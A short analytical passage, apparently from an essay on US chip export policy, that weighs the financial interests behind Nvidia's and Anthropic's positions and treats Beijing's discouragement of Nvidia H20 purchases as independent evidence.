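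So Huang's interest is as good a reason to distrust him as Amodei's is to distrust Amodei, and a reader who discounts only one of them will favor the other without good reason. Nvidia and Anthropic also have financial ties. Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in a private sale in November, as The Tech Portal reports, and Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But Amazon and Google, which each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic therefore has powerful backers that would lose much less than Nvidia from tighter controls.

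Beijing's behaviour is evidence independent of both companies. From August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed back onto the market. This counts against Huang's argument, because a government determined to replace American chips won't stay dependent on them just because they are for sale. It also counts somewhat against Amodei's, since Beijing was apparently willing to forgo some of the computing power that he thinks will decide the contest.
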